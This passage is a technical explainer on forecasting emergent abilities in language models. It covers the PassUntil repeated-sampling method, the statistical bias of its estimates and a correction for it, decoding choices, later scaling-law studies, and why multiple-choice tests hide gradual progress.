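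The researchers fitted this formula to the smaller models:

−(average of ln pass rate) = α·C^(−k).

The pass rate is the success rate on one problem, the average runs over problems, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. As C grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and pass rates rise towards 100%. If k were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in compute would roughly halve the right-hand side, raising a problem's pass rate from 1% to 10%.

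Averaging logarithms gives the hardest problems a lot of weight. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its ordinary average is 45%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 3%. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single problem with a measured pass rate of zero makes the average unusable. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model had solved at least once within a large sampling budget, whose size the report doesn't give.

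Problems that the small models never solve and GPT-4 often solves are the best candidates for a sudden ability, but this restriction excludes them from the fit. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into groups by difficulty and made a forecast for each group. The forecast was accurate for the 23 problems in the published plot. This is good evidence that pass rates are predictable on problems that small models sometimes solve. OpenAI's researchers supposed that the same formula holds for the rest of HumanEval, but they could not check this where the small models scored zero.

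The restriction can also distort the pass rates of the problems that stay in. Suppose a small model has a true pass rate of 0.01% on each of many hard problems and makes 1,000 attempts at each. It will solve about one in ten of them at least once, and only those can stay in the fit. Its measured pass rate on each of those is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the true rate. A larger model that solves the same problems 5% of the time gets no such boost, so the measured improvement is too small. The distortion disappears if the number of attempts per problem is many times larger than 1/p, where p is the lowest true pass rate, but p isn't known beforehand.

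Researchers who fit computer models to human and animal behaviour had met the same difficulty. They often need the logarithm of the probability that a model produces a particular response, and can estimate it only by running the model many times. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) compares running the model a fixed number of times with running it until it first produces that response. With a fixed number of runs, the plain estimate of the logarithm has infinite bias, because there is always some chance that no run produces the response, and the logarithm of zero is negative infinity. Adding one to the counts makes the bias finite but cannot remove it.

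They compare the difficulty to losing the first 100 bets on a slot machine. A gambler deciding whether to play on doesn't need to know whether the win rate is 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, since all three are poor. But the three rates are far apart on a logarithmic scale.

### The PassUntil procedure

Hu and colleagues brought this kind of stopping rule to the debate on emergence in October 2023. Their method, PassUntil, treats each item as follows:

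1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Check it at once.
3. Repeat until r answers have passed, where r is a number chosen in advance.
4. Record the total number of attempts, K, and take r/K as the estimated success rate.

If r is 2 and the second correct answer comes on attempt 400, the estimate for that item is 0.5%. The score for the whole test is the average of these estimates over its items. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 to save computing time. The check can be anything a program can apply, such as unit tests, a comparison with a reference answer, or another model's judgment that the answer is better than one from GPT-4.

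The stopping rule uses one or two attempts on an item that the model usually gets right and thousands on one that it almost never does. A fixed number of attempts would be simpler to run, but it is hard to find a number that is practical and large enough for the hardest items.

The formula r/K follows from the probabilities of the different possible values of K. Let p be the success rate on the item, and assume that attempts are independent, which holds if the model starts afresh from the same prompt each time. The last attempt is always a success, because that is when sampling stops. The other K − 1 attempts contain r − 1 successes, in any order. Each particular order has probability p^r (1 − p)^(K − r), and the number of orders is the binomial coefficient "K − 1 choose r − 1", so

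P(K) = (K − 1 choose r − 1) · p^r · (1 − p)^(K − r).

Statisticians call this the negative binomial distribution of the number of failures, K − r. With r = 1, it reduces to (1 − p)^(K − 1) · p, the probability of K − 1 failures and then a success.

The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of p that makes the observed K most probable. The binomial coefficient doesn't depend on p, so the estimate is the p that maximizes r ln p + (K − r) ln(1 − p). The slope of this expression is r/p − (K − r)/(1 − p), which is zero when p = r/K. An analyst who had planned K attempts and seen r successes would get the same estimate.

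For answers of a single token, Miller recommends reading the probability of the correct answer from the model instead of sampling. Hu and colleagues give two reasons why this fails for longer answers. First, many tasks have more than one correct answer. A program that sorts a list can use different variable names or a different algorithm, so a model that nearly always writes a working program may give the reference program a probability close to zero. Second, a single correct string can be split into tokens in several ways. GPT-4's tokenizer can produce "123" as one, two or three tokens, and each version has its own probability. The probability of one reference answer in one tokenization is therefore only a lower limit on the success rate, and is often far below it.

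If the model writes out its reasoning first, the calculation would also have to add up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that ends in the right answer. Sampling accounts for all of them automatically, because it counts every correct answer regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

### Bias in the estimate

Maximum likelihood doesn't guarantee that an estimate is right on average, and r/K is on average too high. If a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, half of the time the first toss is heads and the estimate is 100%. A quarter of the time, heads first comes on the second toss and the estimate is 50%, and an eighth of the time it comes on the third and the estimate is 33%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the estimate is 69%, although the coin's true rate is 50%.

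In general, the average of 1/K is the sum of p(1 − p)^(k − 1)/k over all k from 1 upwards, which comes to

p ln(1/p)/(1 − p).

This estimate is much too high at small success rates. The table gives the average estimate over many runs, with no limit on the number of attempts.

| True success rate | Average estimate, r = 1 | Average estimate, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.6% | 16.5% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
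| 0.1% | 0.69% | 0.20% |
| 0.01% | 0.092% | 0.020% |

With r = 1, the average estimate is 4.7 times too high at a true rate of 1% and 6.9 times too high at 0.1%. Early successes cause most of the overestimate. At a true rate of 0.1%, about one run in a hundred succeeds within the first ten attempts and gives an estimate of 10% or more. These runs contribute over 40% of the average. The median run needs 693 attempts and gives an estimate of 0.14%, close to the true rate. But a test score is an average over items, so one item with an early success can dominate it.

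With r = 2, the estimate is nearly double the true value at small success rates. This distorts a scaling curve less than the error with r = 1, because multiplying every model's score by the same factor moves the curve up on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. With r = 1, the factor grows as the success rate falls, so the estimates for weak models are inflated more than those for strong ones. In the table, the true success rate rises a thousandfold from bottom to top, but the average estimate rises only 278-fold with r = 1 and 828-fold with r = 2. A steady rise would look flatter than it is and would seem to slow down.

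The correction is to leave out the last attempt, which is a success by design and so provides no information about p. This gives the estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1), which equals p on average for any r of at least 2. Multiplying P(K) by (r − 1)/(K − 1) changes the binomial coefficient to "K − 2 choose r − 2". The result is p times the probability of needing exactly K − 1 attempts to get r − 1 successes, and those probabilities add up to 1 over all values of K.

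For r = 1, the only unbiased estimate of the success rate is 100% if the first attempt succeeds and 0% otherwise. This is the same as ordinary scoring with one attempt per item, so it brings back the zero floor. Avoiding both bias and the zero floor requires at least two successes per item, which doubles the average number of attempts. Even then, a single item gives a very rough estimate. At a true rate of 0.1%, the standard deviation of 1/(K − 1) is 2.4 times the rate, and it takes about 100 items to reduce this to a quarter of the rate.

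One success is enough to estimate the logarithm of the success rate, which OpenAI's formula uses. If the first success comes on attempt K, van Opheusden and colleagues use the estimate −(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1)), or zero if K is 1. This estimate is right on average at every success rate above zero. A first success on attempt 100 gives −5.18, which corresponds to a success rate of 0.56%. The standard deviation never exceeds 1.28, however low the success rate. For an average over 23 problems, like those in OpenAI's plot, it would be at most 0.27, which corresponds to an error of about 30% in the pass rate. OpenAI could have used this estimate without dropping any problem that the models can solve at all, but the hardest ones might have required an enormous number of attempts.

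Hu and colleagues do not discuss the bias of r/K, and its effect on their results is hard to judge. They plot ln(−ln(score)) against the logarithm of the number of parameters, which turns a curve of the same form as OpenAI's into a straight line. If all items in a test had the same success rate, the bias with r = 1 would make this line 17% to 19% steeper between success rates of 0.01% and 10%, rather than flatter as on an ordinary logarithmic axis, and would hardly bend it. The bias could have affected their estimate of the speed of improvement, but it is unlikely to have changed which curves looked straight.

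It is also unclear how much the paper used r/K, if at all. For two HumanEval problems, it lists estimated success rates at six model sizes, and every value is a whole multiple of 1/1,600. The highest is 0.796875, or 1,275 out of 1,600. Neither 1/K nor 2/K can equal that, since the nearest possible values are 2/3 and 1. The figures look like counts of successes in a fixed 1,600 attempts, which would be free of the bias, but the paper doesn't explain them. It is uncertain whether anyone has published a check of the curves for this bias. For items with r = 2, a check would need no new sampling, because anyone with the recorded values of K could replace 2/K with 1/(K − 1) and plot the curves again.

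### Cost and the cap on attempts

A model with a success rate of p needs an average of 1/p attempts to succeed once and r/p attempts to succeed r times. The actual number varies widely. At a success rate of 0.1%, the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average, but one run in twenty needs about 3,000 or more.

The hardest items take up nearly all of the attempts. If a model has a success rate of 50% on 90 items of a 100-item test and 0.1% on the other ten, then with r = 1 the 90 easier items take about 180 attempts in total and the ten hard ones about 10,000. Those ten items add only 0.01 percentage points to the model's true average score, so the extra attempts are worthwhile only if the hard items matter in themselves, as they do when researchers look for the beginnings of an ability. The models with the lowest success rates need the most attempts, but they are usually small, so each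 attempt takes little compute. The smallest model that Hu and colleagues trained had about 36 million parameters, not counting its token embeddings.

PassUntil also requires checking every answer, so it suits tasks with an automatic check. Running unit tests thousands of times is practical, but having people grade thousands of essays usually isn't. The check must be very accurate, because if it wrongly accepts one answer in 10,000, a model that can't do the task will seem to succeed at least 0.01% of the time.

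Sampling would never stop on an item the model cannot solve, so Hu and colleagues capped attempts at 10,000 per item on HumanEval and 100,000 on their other tasks. They describe the resolution of PassUntil as infinite in theory, but the cap limits it in practice. By the rule of three, the upper bound on an item's success rate is 0.03% after 10,000 failed attempts and 0.003% after 100,000. A zero at the cap is much stronger evidence that a model can't solve an item than a zero on an ordinary test, but it still can't distinguish a very low success rate from zero.

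On three of eight BIG-bench tasks with unusual patterns to copy or reverse, one or both of the two smallest models scored zero even at the cap of 100,000 attempts per item. Each task had 20 items, so a zero means two million failed attempts and puts an upper bound of 0.00015% on the average success rate for those items. The fitted curves leave out these zeros because ln(−ln(score)) has no finite value at zero. Each affected curve therefore starts at the first model that succeeds, which is a milder form of OpenAI's selection effect.

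A zero can still mislead, as it does on the harder of the two listed HumanEval problems. The estimated success rate there is zero for the three smallest models and 0.0625% for the next, which has 0.5 billion parameters. If each rate comes from 1,600 attempts, as the multiples of 0.0625% suggest, the larger model succeeded once. That is too little evidence to conclude that it is better than the smaller ones. The upper bound for each of them is 0.19%, three times the larger model's measured rate.

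### Sampled answers and the single most likely answer

PassUntil measures how often a model is right when it picks its words partly at random. Many benchmarks instead score one fixed answer per item, usually from *greedy decoding*, which is equivalent to sampling at temperature zero. Beam search, another common method, keeps several partial answers and returns the most probable complete answer it finds. Hu and colleagues designed PassUntil only for random sampling and left its relation to beam search for later work.

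The choice matters because greedy decoding can itself create a jump. In a made-up example, four models of increasing size answer an item correctly with probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30% and 45%, and the most common wrong answer has a probability of 40% for all four. If each answer is a single token, sampling shows a gradual rise from 5% to 45%. Greedy decoding gives the wrong answer for the first three models and the right one for the fourth, so the score goes from 0 to 100%.

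On a test whose items vary in difficulty, the correct answer becomes the model's most likely answer at a different model size for each item, so the total score rises more smoothly. If the items are similar, such as sums with the same number of digits, this may happen at about the same size for most of them. Adding more items of the same kind wouldn't reveal the earlier improvement, because the smaller models' score on those items under greedy decoding really is zero.

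*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues more broadly that strictly deterministic decoding hides abilities that a model already has and that sampling would show. This is reasonable if having an ability means giving the right answer with some probability. But if a product always returns the greedy answer, its users will never see a correct answer that always ranks second. Sampling can also make a model look worse. If a model's most likely answer to an item is correct and has a probability of 60%, the item scores 100% under greedy decoding but averages 60% when one answer is sampled.

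Published results often mix the two methods. *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025) reports HumanEval scores for one attempt with greedy decoding and for ten attempts with sampling at a temperature of 0.8 (pass@10, the probability that at least one of the ten succeeds). The one-attempt score doesn't show how often a sampled answer would pass. The standard models with 1.6 and 2.8 billion parameters both score 18.3% with greedy decoding, or 30 of 164 problems. Repeating that test would give the same answers, but repeated sampling might show which model solves the problems more often.

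Sampled success rates also depend on the temperature. A low temperature favours the most probable tokens, which tends to raise the success rate when the right answer is the model's most likely one and lower it when a wrong answer is more likely. Hu and colleagues don't discuss the temperature they used, so another team could follow the same procedure with the same models and get different values of K.

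### Why guessing must score zero

Hu and colleagues state that PassUntil, in its current form, applies only where random guessing scores zero. On a multiple-choice item with four options, a model that guesses at random succeeds after four attempts on average. Sampling then stops, so the recorded K reflects the number of options. With r = 1, the estimate is also biased upward and averages 46% for such a model, almost twice the 25% expected from guessing.

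The unbiased form with r = 2 would lower the average to 25%, but it would still measure guessing. A higher r would make the figure more precise but wouldn't show how many successes came from knowledge. Hu and colleagues left scaling curves for such tasks to future research.

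## What repeated attempts showed about small models

Before training any models of their own, Hu and colleagues ran a pilot on four small public models, two from the Pythia family and two from Meta's OPT family. The models had to name a film from a string of emoji in one BIG-bench task, Emoji Movie, and work out a date from a short description in another, Date Understanding. The researchers sampled 1, 100 or 10,000 answers to each item and counted the items with at least one correct answer.

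| Model | Films, 1 attempt | Films, 100 | Films, 10,000 | Dates, 1 attempt | Dates, 100 | Dates, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million | 0 of 41 | 2 | 31 | 0 of 50 | 8 | 42 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0 of 41 | 7 | 38 | 2 of 50 | 18 | 46 |
| OPT, 350 million | 0 of 41 | 4 | 33 | 0 of 50 | 4 | 37 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 0 of 41 | 12 | 39 | 1 of 50 | 12 | 46 |

With one attempt per item, all four models score zero on the films. With 10,000 attempts, each model names at least three quarters of the films at least once. So the models can sometimes succeed on items where they score zero with one attempt. But 10,000 attempts also allow many lucky successes, especially because an answer passed if it contained the film's title anywhere.

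Counting the items a model solves at least once is a crude way to compare models, because the count can't exceed the number of items. With 100 attempts, the larger Pythia model names 7 films and the smaller one names 2. With 10,000 attempts, they name 38 and 31. Plotting a scaling curve requires the success rate itself, which PassUntil estimates.

### Fourteen models trained for the purpose

For the main study, Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, with 36 million to 2.45 billion parameters. They kept the networks' proportions similar and used 20 training tokens per parameter, so that the models in a series would differ mainly in scale. One series was trained only on computer code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. In both, the training loss fell with model size along the expected curve.

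The researchers tested both series on HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems that OpenAI had used for its GPT-4 forecast. They also tested the code-and-text series on Emoji Movie, which has 41 items, and on Date Understanding, from which they removed three items whose answers a model could copy from the question, leaving 47.

Some small models succeeded on only around 0.001% of attempts. A model at that level would score above zero on about one in a thousand ordinary 100-item tests. Yet the success rates rose steadily with model size. Even the largest model named the right film on 0.26% of attempts. With one attempt at each of the 41 items, it would have scored zero about nine times in ten.

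This is good evidence that models improve even while their ordinary score is still zero. But on Emoji Movie, the study did not test models large enough for the ordinary score to start rising, so it could not show that the slow early improvement leads into the jump other researchers had seen in much larger models.

### A formula for success rates

Hu and colleagues derived a formula for these curves from the scaling law for loss. As models grow, their average loss falls as

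loss = cN^(−a) + L₀,

where N is the number of parameters and c and a are positive constants. L₀ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets because text is partly unpredictable.

If the loss on a single token also follows this law, the token's probability, e^(−loss), is exp(−cN^(−a) − L₀), with its own values of c, a and L₀. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these over all its tokens. Three further assumptions simplify the product:

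- One correct answer is so much more probable than all the others that its probability stands for the success rate.
- The irreducible loss is zero for every token, so a good enough model would always get the item right.
- The loss falls at the same speed for every token, so all the tokens share one value of a.

The exponents then add up, and the result is the task scaling law:

success rate = exp(−cN^(−a)),

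where c is now the sum of the constants for the separate tokens. Taking the logarithm, changing the sign and taking the logarithm again gives

ln(−ln(success rate)) = ln c − a ln N.

Plotted against ln N, this is a straight line with slope −a.

A straight line on these axes can look like a sudden jump on ordinary ones. If a is 0.5 and a model succeeds 0.01% of the time, models 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger succeed 5%, 40% and 75% of the time. Longer answers make the jump come later. Having five times as many tokens in the answer makes c about five times as high, which raises the whole line without changing its slope.

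The formula is more convincing than its derivation. Hu and colleagues assume that a single correct answer dominates, though they note that many tasks have several. A law for average loss over large amounts of text also need not hold for each token of an answer. It is safer to treat the formula as a guess about the shape of the curve and judge it by its forecasts.

### Whole tests and single items

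The simplest way to use the formula is to average the success rates over all items and fit one line to the averages. Hu and colleagues call this a dataset-level fit. It works badly when items differ a lot in difficulty, as these two HumanEval problems do.

| Parameters | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| 36 million | 0.4% | 0 |
| 109 million | 5.1% | 0 |
| 241 million | 35.1% | 0 |
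| 499 million | 36.3% | 0.06% |
| 892 million | 56.8% | 0.19% |
| 1.5 billion | 79.7% | 0.81% |

For models up to 1.5 billion parameters, nearly all of the growth in the average success rate comes from the easier problem. That growth has to slow down soon because a success rate can't exceed 100%, and the rate on the harder problem is still far too low to make up for the slowdown. A single line fitted to the average doesn't account for this, and predicts an average of 49% for the 2.45-billion-parameter model. Separate lines for the two problems predict 81% and 1.6%, an average of 41%.

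Hu and colleagues therefore also fitted a line to each item and averaged the forecasts. They found that items differ in where they start and how fast they improve, and that some depart noticeably from the formula. The easier problem in the table is one of the less regular items. Its success rate hardly changes between 241 and 499 million parameters, while the fitted line rises from 26% to 47%.

The harder problem, by contrast, has too few successes. If each rate comes from 1,600 attempts, as seems likely from the figures, the three rates above zero represent 1, 3 and 13 successes, so the line through them is very uncertain.

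For items with too few successes to fit, the researchers used the loss on a reference answer instead. They estimated how loss relates to success rate on easier items, then used that relation to convert the largest model's forecast loss on each hard item into a success rate. The conversion factor had to come from the same task because it varied between tasks, from about 0.22 on HumanEval to 0.43 on Emoji Movie and 0.96 on Date Understanding.

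On the hardest items, where counting attempts should help most, the per-item forecasts depend on a relation learned from easier items, so they do not test repeated sampling alone. Hu and colleagues had themselves objected that loss does not measure how well a model performs a programming task.

### Forecasts for the largest model

The researchers fitted the formula to the six smaller models in each series and forecast the success rate of the seventh.

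| Test and series | Measured | Dataset-level forecast | Error | Per-item forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | +9% | 5.99% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | +21% | 4.40% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | +9% | 0.352% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | −9% | 0.311% | +19% |

Per-item fitting improved three of the four forecasts and made the one for Emoji Movie worse. Hu and colleagues report the error of 0.05% in their abstract, but all four forecasts together are a better guide to the method's typical accuracy. Two missed by 2 or 3%, and one missed by 19%.

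The best result was also partly luck. The forecast missed the largest model's measured success rate by 0.003 percentage points. If the model made 1,600 attempts at each HumanEval problem, that measured rate has a standard error of up to 0.05 points, so even a perfect forecast of the true rate could easily have missed by more.

All four forecasts extrapolate only a short way. The largest model has 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.5 times as much training compute, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. Many smooth curves would give similar forecasts over such a short range. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried the method on models of 10 billion parameters or more.

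Still, the forecasts for Date Understanding and Emoji Movie used success rates that an ordinary test would usually have reported as zero. A forecaster with only those zeros would have had nothing to fit, so coming within 20% of a success rate of 0.26% is a real advance.

### Later tests of the formula

It is uncertain whether any other group has repeated these experiments with the PassUntil stopping rule. The closest later studies test the same kind of formula but use a fixed number of attempts.

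Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied eight Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, for k up to 10,000. Their main results are for 128 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. They fitted

−ln(pass@k) = E + B·C^(−a),

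where C is training compute and E, B and a depend on k. Without E, this is the task scaling law with compute in place of model size.

With one attempt per problem, E was about 2, so the fitted success rate levels off at around 14%. This conflicts with Hu and colleagues' assumption that a good enough model would always succeed. Differences between problems may explain part of the plateau. If the models improve on one problem in seven and hardly ever solve the rest on a single attempt, the average will level off near 14% even though no single problem has a ceiling. With about 100 attempts or more, E was practically zero and the simpler formula fitted.

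Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also tested how far ahead the formula can forecast. They predicted the results of the model with the most compute from models with less, lowering the upper compute limit step by step. For one attempt or 100, the forecasts were reliable only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the minimum was nearer a thirtieth. These ranges are much wider than the 2.5-fold step in the PassUntil study, but they do not extend to the very small models in which rare successes would be most useful.

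Their results give some support to using loss on the hardest items. A third version of their formula replaced compute with the probability that a model assigns to reference solutions. Its fitted constants stayed stable even when they used only models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its forecasts were not clearly better overall.

A larger study tested the formula on models that already do fairly well. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted −ln(accuracy) as a power of compute, after correcting multiple-choice scores for guessing, and forecast the results of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2 percentage points. The error was 5% of the measured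 score on HumanEval (1.7 points) and 13% on another programming test.

But Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to scores at least five points above random, because lower scores were too noisy. Of the four success rates that Hu and colleagues measured for their largest models, only the 5.99% on HumanEval would have qualified. The Apple study provides strong evidence for the formula once a model has visible ability. It provides little evidence about the range below the zero floor, and its fits became unreliable when the researchers used only small training budgets.

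Another approach uses no sampling. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) group Hu and colleagues' method with others that have worked well when evaluations are plentiful or models score above chance. They point out that many advanced tests need human experts or expensive experiments to check an answer, which makes thousands of attempts impractical.

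Patel and colleagues run an expert's written solution through the model and measure, for example, how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most probable choices. A model may rank a good next step highly long before it can produce a full solution. In one experiment, they fitted such measures to early checkpoints of a model with 7 billion parameters and forecast its accuracy after 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for forecasts from compute and 5.9 from loss. However, the tests were multiple-choice, and they have not shown that the forecasts work for hard reasoning problems.

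### Accelerated emergence

Hu and colleagues also found tasks that did not fit their formula. These were among the eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model has to infer an unusual rule from four worked examples. One task is to rewrite 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and another is to repeat a list of letters unchanged.

On five of the eight tasks, improvement sped up with model size. Success rates now rose smoothly from very low levels instead of jumping from zero, but ln(−ln(success rate)) fell faster and faster as ln N grew. Results on the other three tasks were unclear. On some, the smallest models scored zero, which left too few usable points to fit a curve, and on one, improvement slowed slightly. On a task where the correct answer to "10 − 10 =" was 20, larger models did worse, perhaps because they were more likely to subtract.

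The researchers propose defining emergence as this acceleration, which they call super-scaling growth. A straight line counts as ordinary growth, and a curve that flattens counts as slower than ordinary. By this definition, copying letters is emergent, although few people would have thought of it as a breakthrough, while Emoji Movie, a standard example of a sudden ability, is not, because its success rate followed the straight line.

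Each task had only 20 items, and Hu and colleagues fitted only the average success rate across them. They reasoned that items testing a single skill should be about equally hard. If difficulty varies, averaging alone can create acceleration. Suppose all items follow the formula with a = 1, but c is 1 for half of them and 10 for the other half. Each doubling in size then lowers ln(−ln(success rate)) by the same 0.69 for every item. For the average, the drop per doubling grows from 0.34, as the score goes from 31% to 43%, to 0.63, as it goes from 74% to 85%. At much lower success rates, mixing easy and hard items has the opposite effect, so it cannot explain acceleration among the weakest models.

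### Chains of steps and alternative routes

Hu and colleagues proved that long chains of steps, a popular explanation of sudden abilities, cannot produce acceleration if each step follows their formula.

The success rates of the steps multiply, so their values of cN^(−a) add up:

−ln(success rate) = c₁N^(−a₁) + c₂N^(−a₂) + …

The steps with large values of a improve quickly, and their terms soon become negligible. The steps that improve most slowly then limit the model's performance, so growth slows. If all steps have the same a, the line stays straight.

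Their alternative explanation is that a model contains several internal routes, or circuits, to the same answer, and only one has to work. The model's success rate is then that of its best route, so ln(−ln(success rate)) is the lowest of several straight lines. Once the model is large enough, a route that improves faster with size overtakes the one that worked best in small models, and the combined curve gets steeper.

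The table gives a made-up example of each. The chain has two steps with c = 4, one with a = 1 and the other with a = 0.25. The first alternative route has c = 4 and a = 0.1, and the second has c = 40 and a = 0.5. The growth exponent is the value of a that would explain the improvement since the previous row.

| Relative model size | Success rate, chain | Growth exponent | Success rate, best route | Growth exponent |
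|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | | 1.8% | |
| 10 | 7% | 0.48 | 4% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 27% | 0.31 | 8% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 49% | 0.26 | 28% | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 67% | 0.25 | 67% | 0.50 |

Hu and colleagues' claim to refute the multi-step explanation holds only under their own definition of emergence. Barak and the Stanford researchers had argued that a chain of steps makes a score look flat and then rise steeply on an ordinary plot. The score for the chain in the table does this, rising from 0.03% to 27% while its growth exponent falls. The theorem also assumes that the steps succeed independently and that none accelerates.

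The evidence for alternative routes is thin. Hu and colleagues fitted a smoothed version with two routes to the success rates, and it matched the five accelerating curves better than a straight line. But this version has four adjustable constants instead of two, for at most seven models, and it becomes the straight line if both routes are identical, so it could hardly have fitted worse than the line. Many other curves with the right bend would have fitted as well, and nobody looked inside the models for the two routes. The researchers themselves call this check superficial.

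They took the idea from research on *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to generalise. One explanation is that a circuit for generalising gradually overtakes a circuit for memorising. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues studied this competition across many model sizes and amounts of training data. They used an algorithmic task, so their results do not show that language models copy dates by two competing routes.

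If the explanation is right, it limits how well any measurement of small models can predict the performance of larger ones. A forecaster who knew the exact success rates of the three smallest models in the best-route example would see a steady exponent of 0.10 and predict 20% for the largest, which actually reaches 67%. Hu and colleagues fitted their accelerating curves to results they already had and did not try to forecast them. The later studies by Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues and by Krajewski and colleagues don't settle the matter, because the formulas they fitted can describe steady or slowing growth but not acceleration.

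## From 2024: multiple-choice tests and the guessing floor

PassUntil works only where guessing scores zero, which rules out multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. In 2024, one group of researchers explained why scores on such tests are hard to predict, and another argued that some sudden rises above the guessing level are real.

### How many items it takes

Take a model that knows the answers to 2% of the items in a large pool. If guessing scores zero, one correct answer is enough to show some ability, and a test of N items produces at least one with probability 1 − 0.98^N. For an 80% chance of this, 0.98^N must be 0.2, so

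N = ln 0.2 / ln 0.98 ≈ 80 items.

On a four-option test, the same model scores 26.5% on average and a pure guesser 25%. One correct answer now shows nothing, so the researcher needs a pass mark that guessers rarely reach. If 5% of guessers may pass, the mark lies 1.645 standard errors above 25%. For the model to pass 80% of the time, its average score must lie another 0.842 standard errors above the mark. The gap of 1.5 points has to cover both distances:

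0.015 = 1.645 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / N) + 0.842 × √(0.265 × 0.735 / N).

Multiplying by √N gives 0.015√N = 0.712 + 0.372, so √N is about 72 and N is about 5,200. Detecting the same knowledge therefore takes 65 times as many items. The table gives the number of items for other cases, found by the same two calculations.

| Share of items known | Open answers | Four options | Two options |
|---|---|---|---|
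| 10% | 16 | 220 | 620 |
| 2% | 80 | 5,200 | 15,500 |
| 1% | 160 | 21,000 | 62,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,600 | 2.1 million | 6.2 million |

If a model knows a tenth as much, detecting its knowledge takes ten times as many open-answer items, but about a hundred times as many multiple-choice items. On a multiple-choice test, the gap between the model's expected score and the guessing floor shrinks tenfold, while the noise from guessing on each item stays the same. The noise in the average score falls only with the square root of the number of items, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many.

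This can make steady progress look sudden. For example, three models of increasing size might know 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the items. On 1,000 open-answer items, the first would score above zero in 63% of tests and the other two almost always would. On 1,000 four-option items, the first would pass the mark in 6% of tests, hardly more often than a guesser, the second in 14%, and the third almost always. A plot of the four-option scores would usually show two models at chance and then a jump.

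### Why more attempts at the same items do not help

Repeated sampling can detect small success rates behind a score of zero, but it fails on multiple-choice tests because random guessing also soon produces a correct answer. Many evaluations take the option to which the model gives the highest probability instead of sampling, so every repetition returns the same answer.

Repeating each item would help if a model that didn't know the answer guessed at random each time. Its chance of getting a four-option item right ten times in a row would be about one in a million, so a model that knew the answer would be easy to identify. But a model can prefer one option without knowing anything. If it nearly always picks the third option, it will be right nearly every time on the quarter of items whose answer happens to be third, and it will seem to know those items however often the researcher repeats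 them. Only new items average out this luck, because it depends on whether the model's preferred option matches the answer key.

Shuffling the options between attempts is a partial remedy. It exposes a preference for the third position, because the correct answer moves around, but not a preference for, say, the longest option.

### From likelihood to accuracy

Besides guessing noise, a multiple-choice score is affected by how a model treats the wrong options, which can change irregularly with model size. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this effect step by step in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The team included all three researchers who made the 2023 argument about metrics.

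They tested five model families, with sizes from 70 million to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each item, they followed the calculation that leads to accuracy:

1. Take the log-likelihood of the correct option, out of everything the model could write at that point.
2. Turn it into a probability.
3. Divide this by the total probability of all the options on offer, which gives the correct option's share.
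4. Score 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

At each step, they measured how strongly the item's score correlates with training compute across the models of a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of items had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities doesn't change rank correlations, because the models stay in the same order. Dividing by the total probability of the options cut the proportion of items above 0.75 to 40%. Scoring by accuracy lowered the correlations further. The patterns were similar on the other benchmarks.

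The third step causes the problem because it brings in the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues give the example of a four-option item where the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong option, but wrong if a single wrong option has all of it. Only a probability above 0.5 guarantees a correct answer.

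A model can also give the correct answer a much higher probability without getting any better at choosing it. If a small model gives each of four options a probability of 0.1% and a larger one gives each of them 1%, the correct answer's probability has risen tenfold, but it is still 25% of the four options' combined probability. When real models were tested on several benchmarks, the probabilities of correct and incorrect options both tended to rise as compute increased. The relation was loose, however, and for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones varied by orders of magnitude.

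These fluctuations don't cancel out over many items. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy changes only if one of them was close to overtaking the correct answer, so the effect depends on the item. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues therefore suggest forecasting the probability of each option on each item separately. They have not shown that this works, and they did not forecast the results of unseen models.

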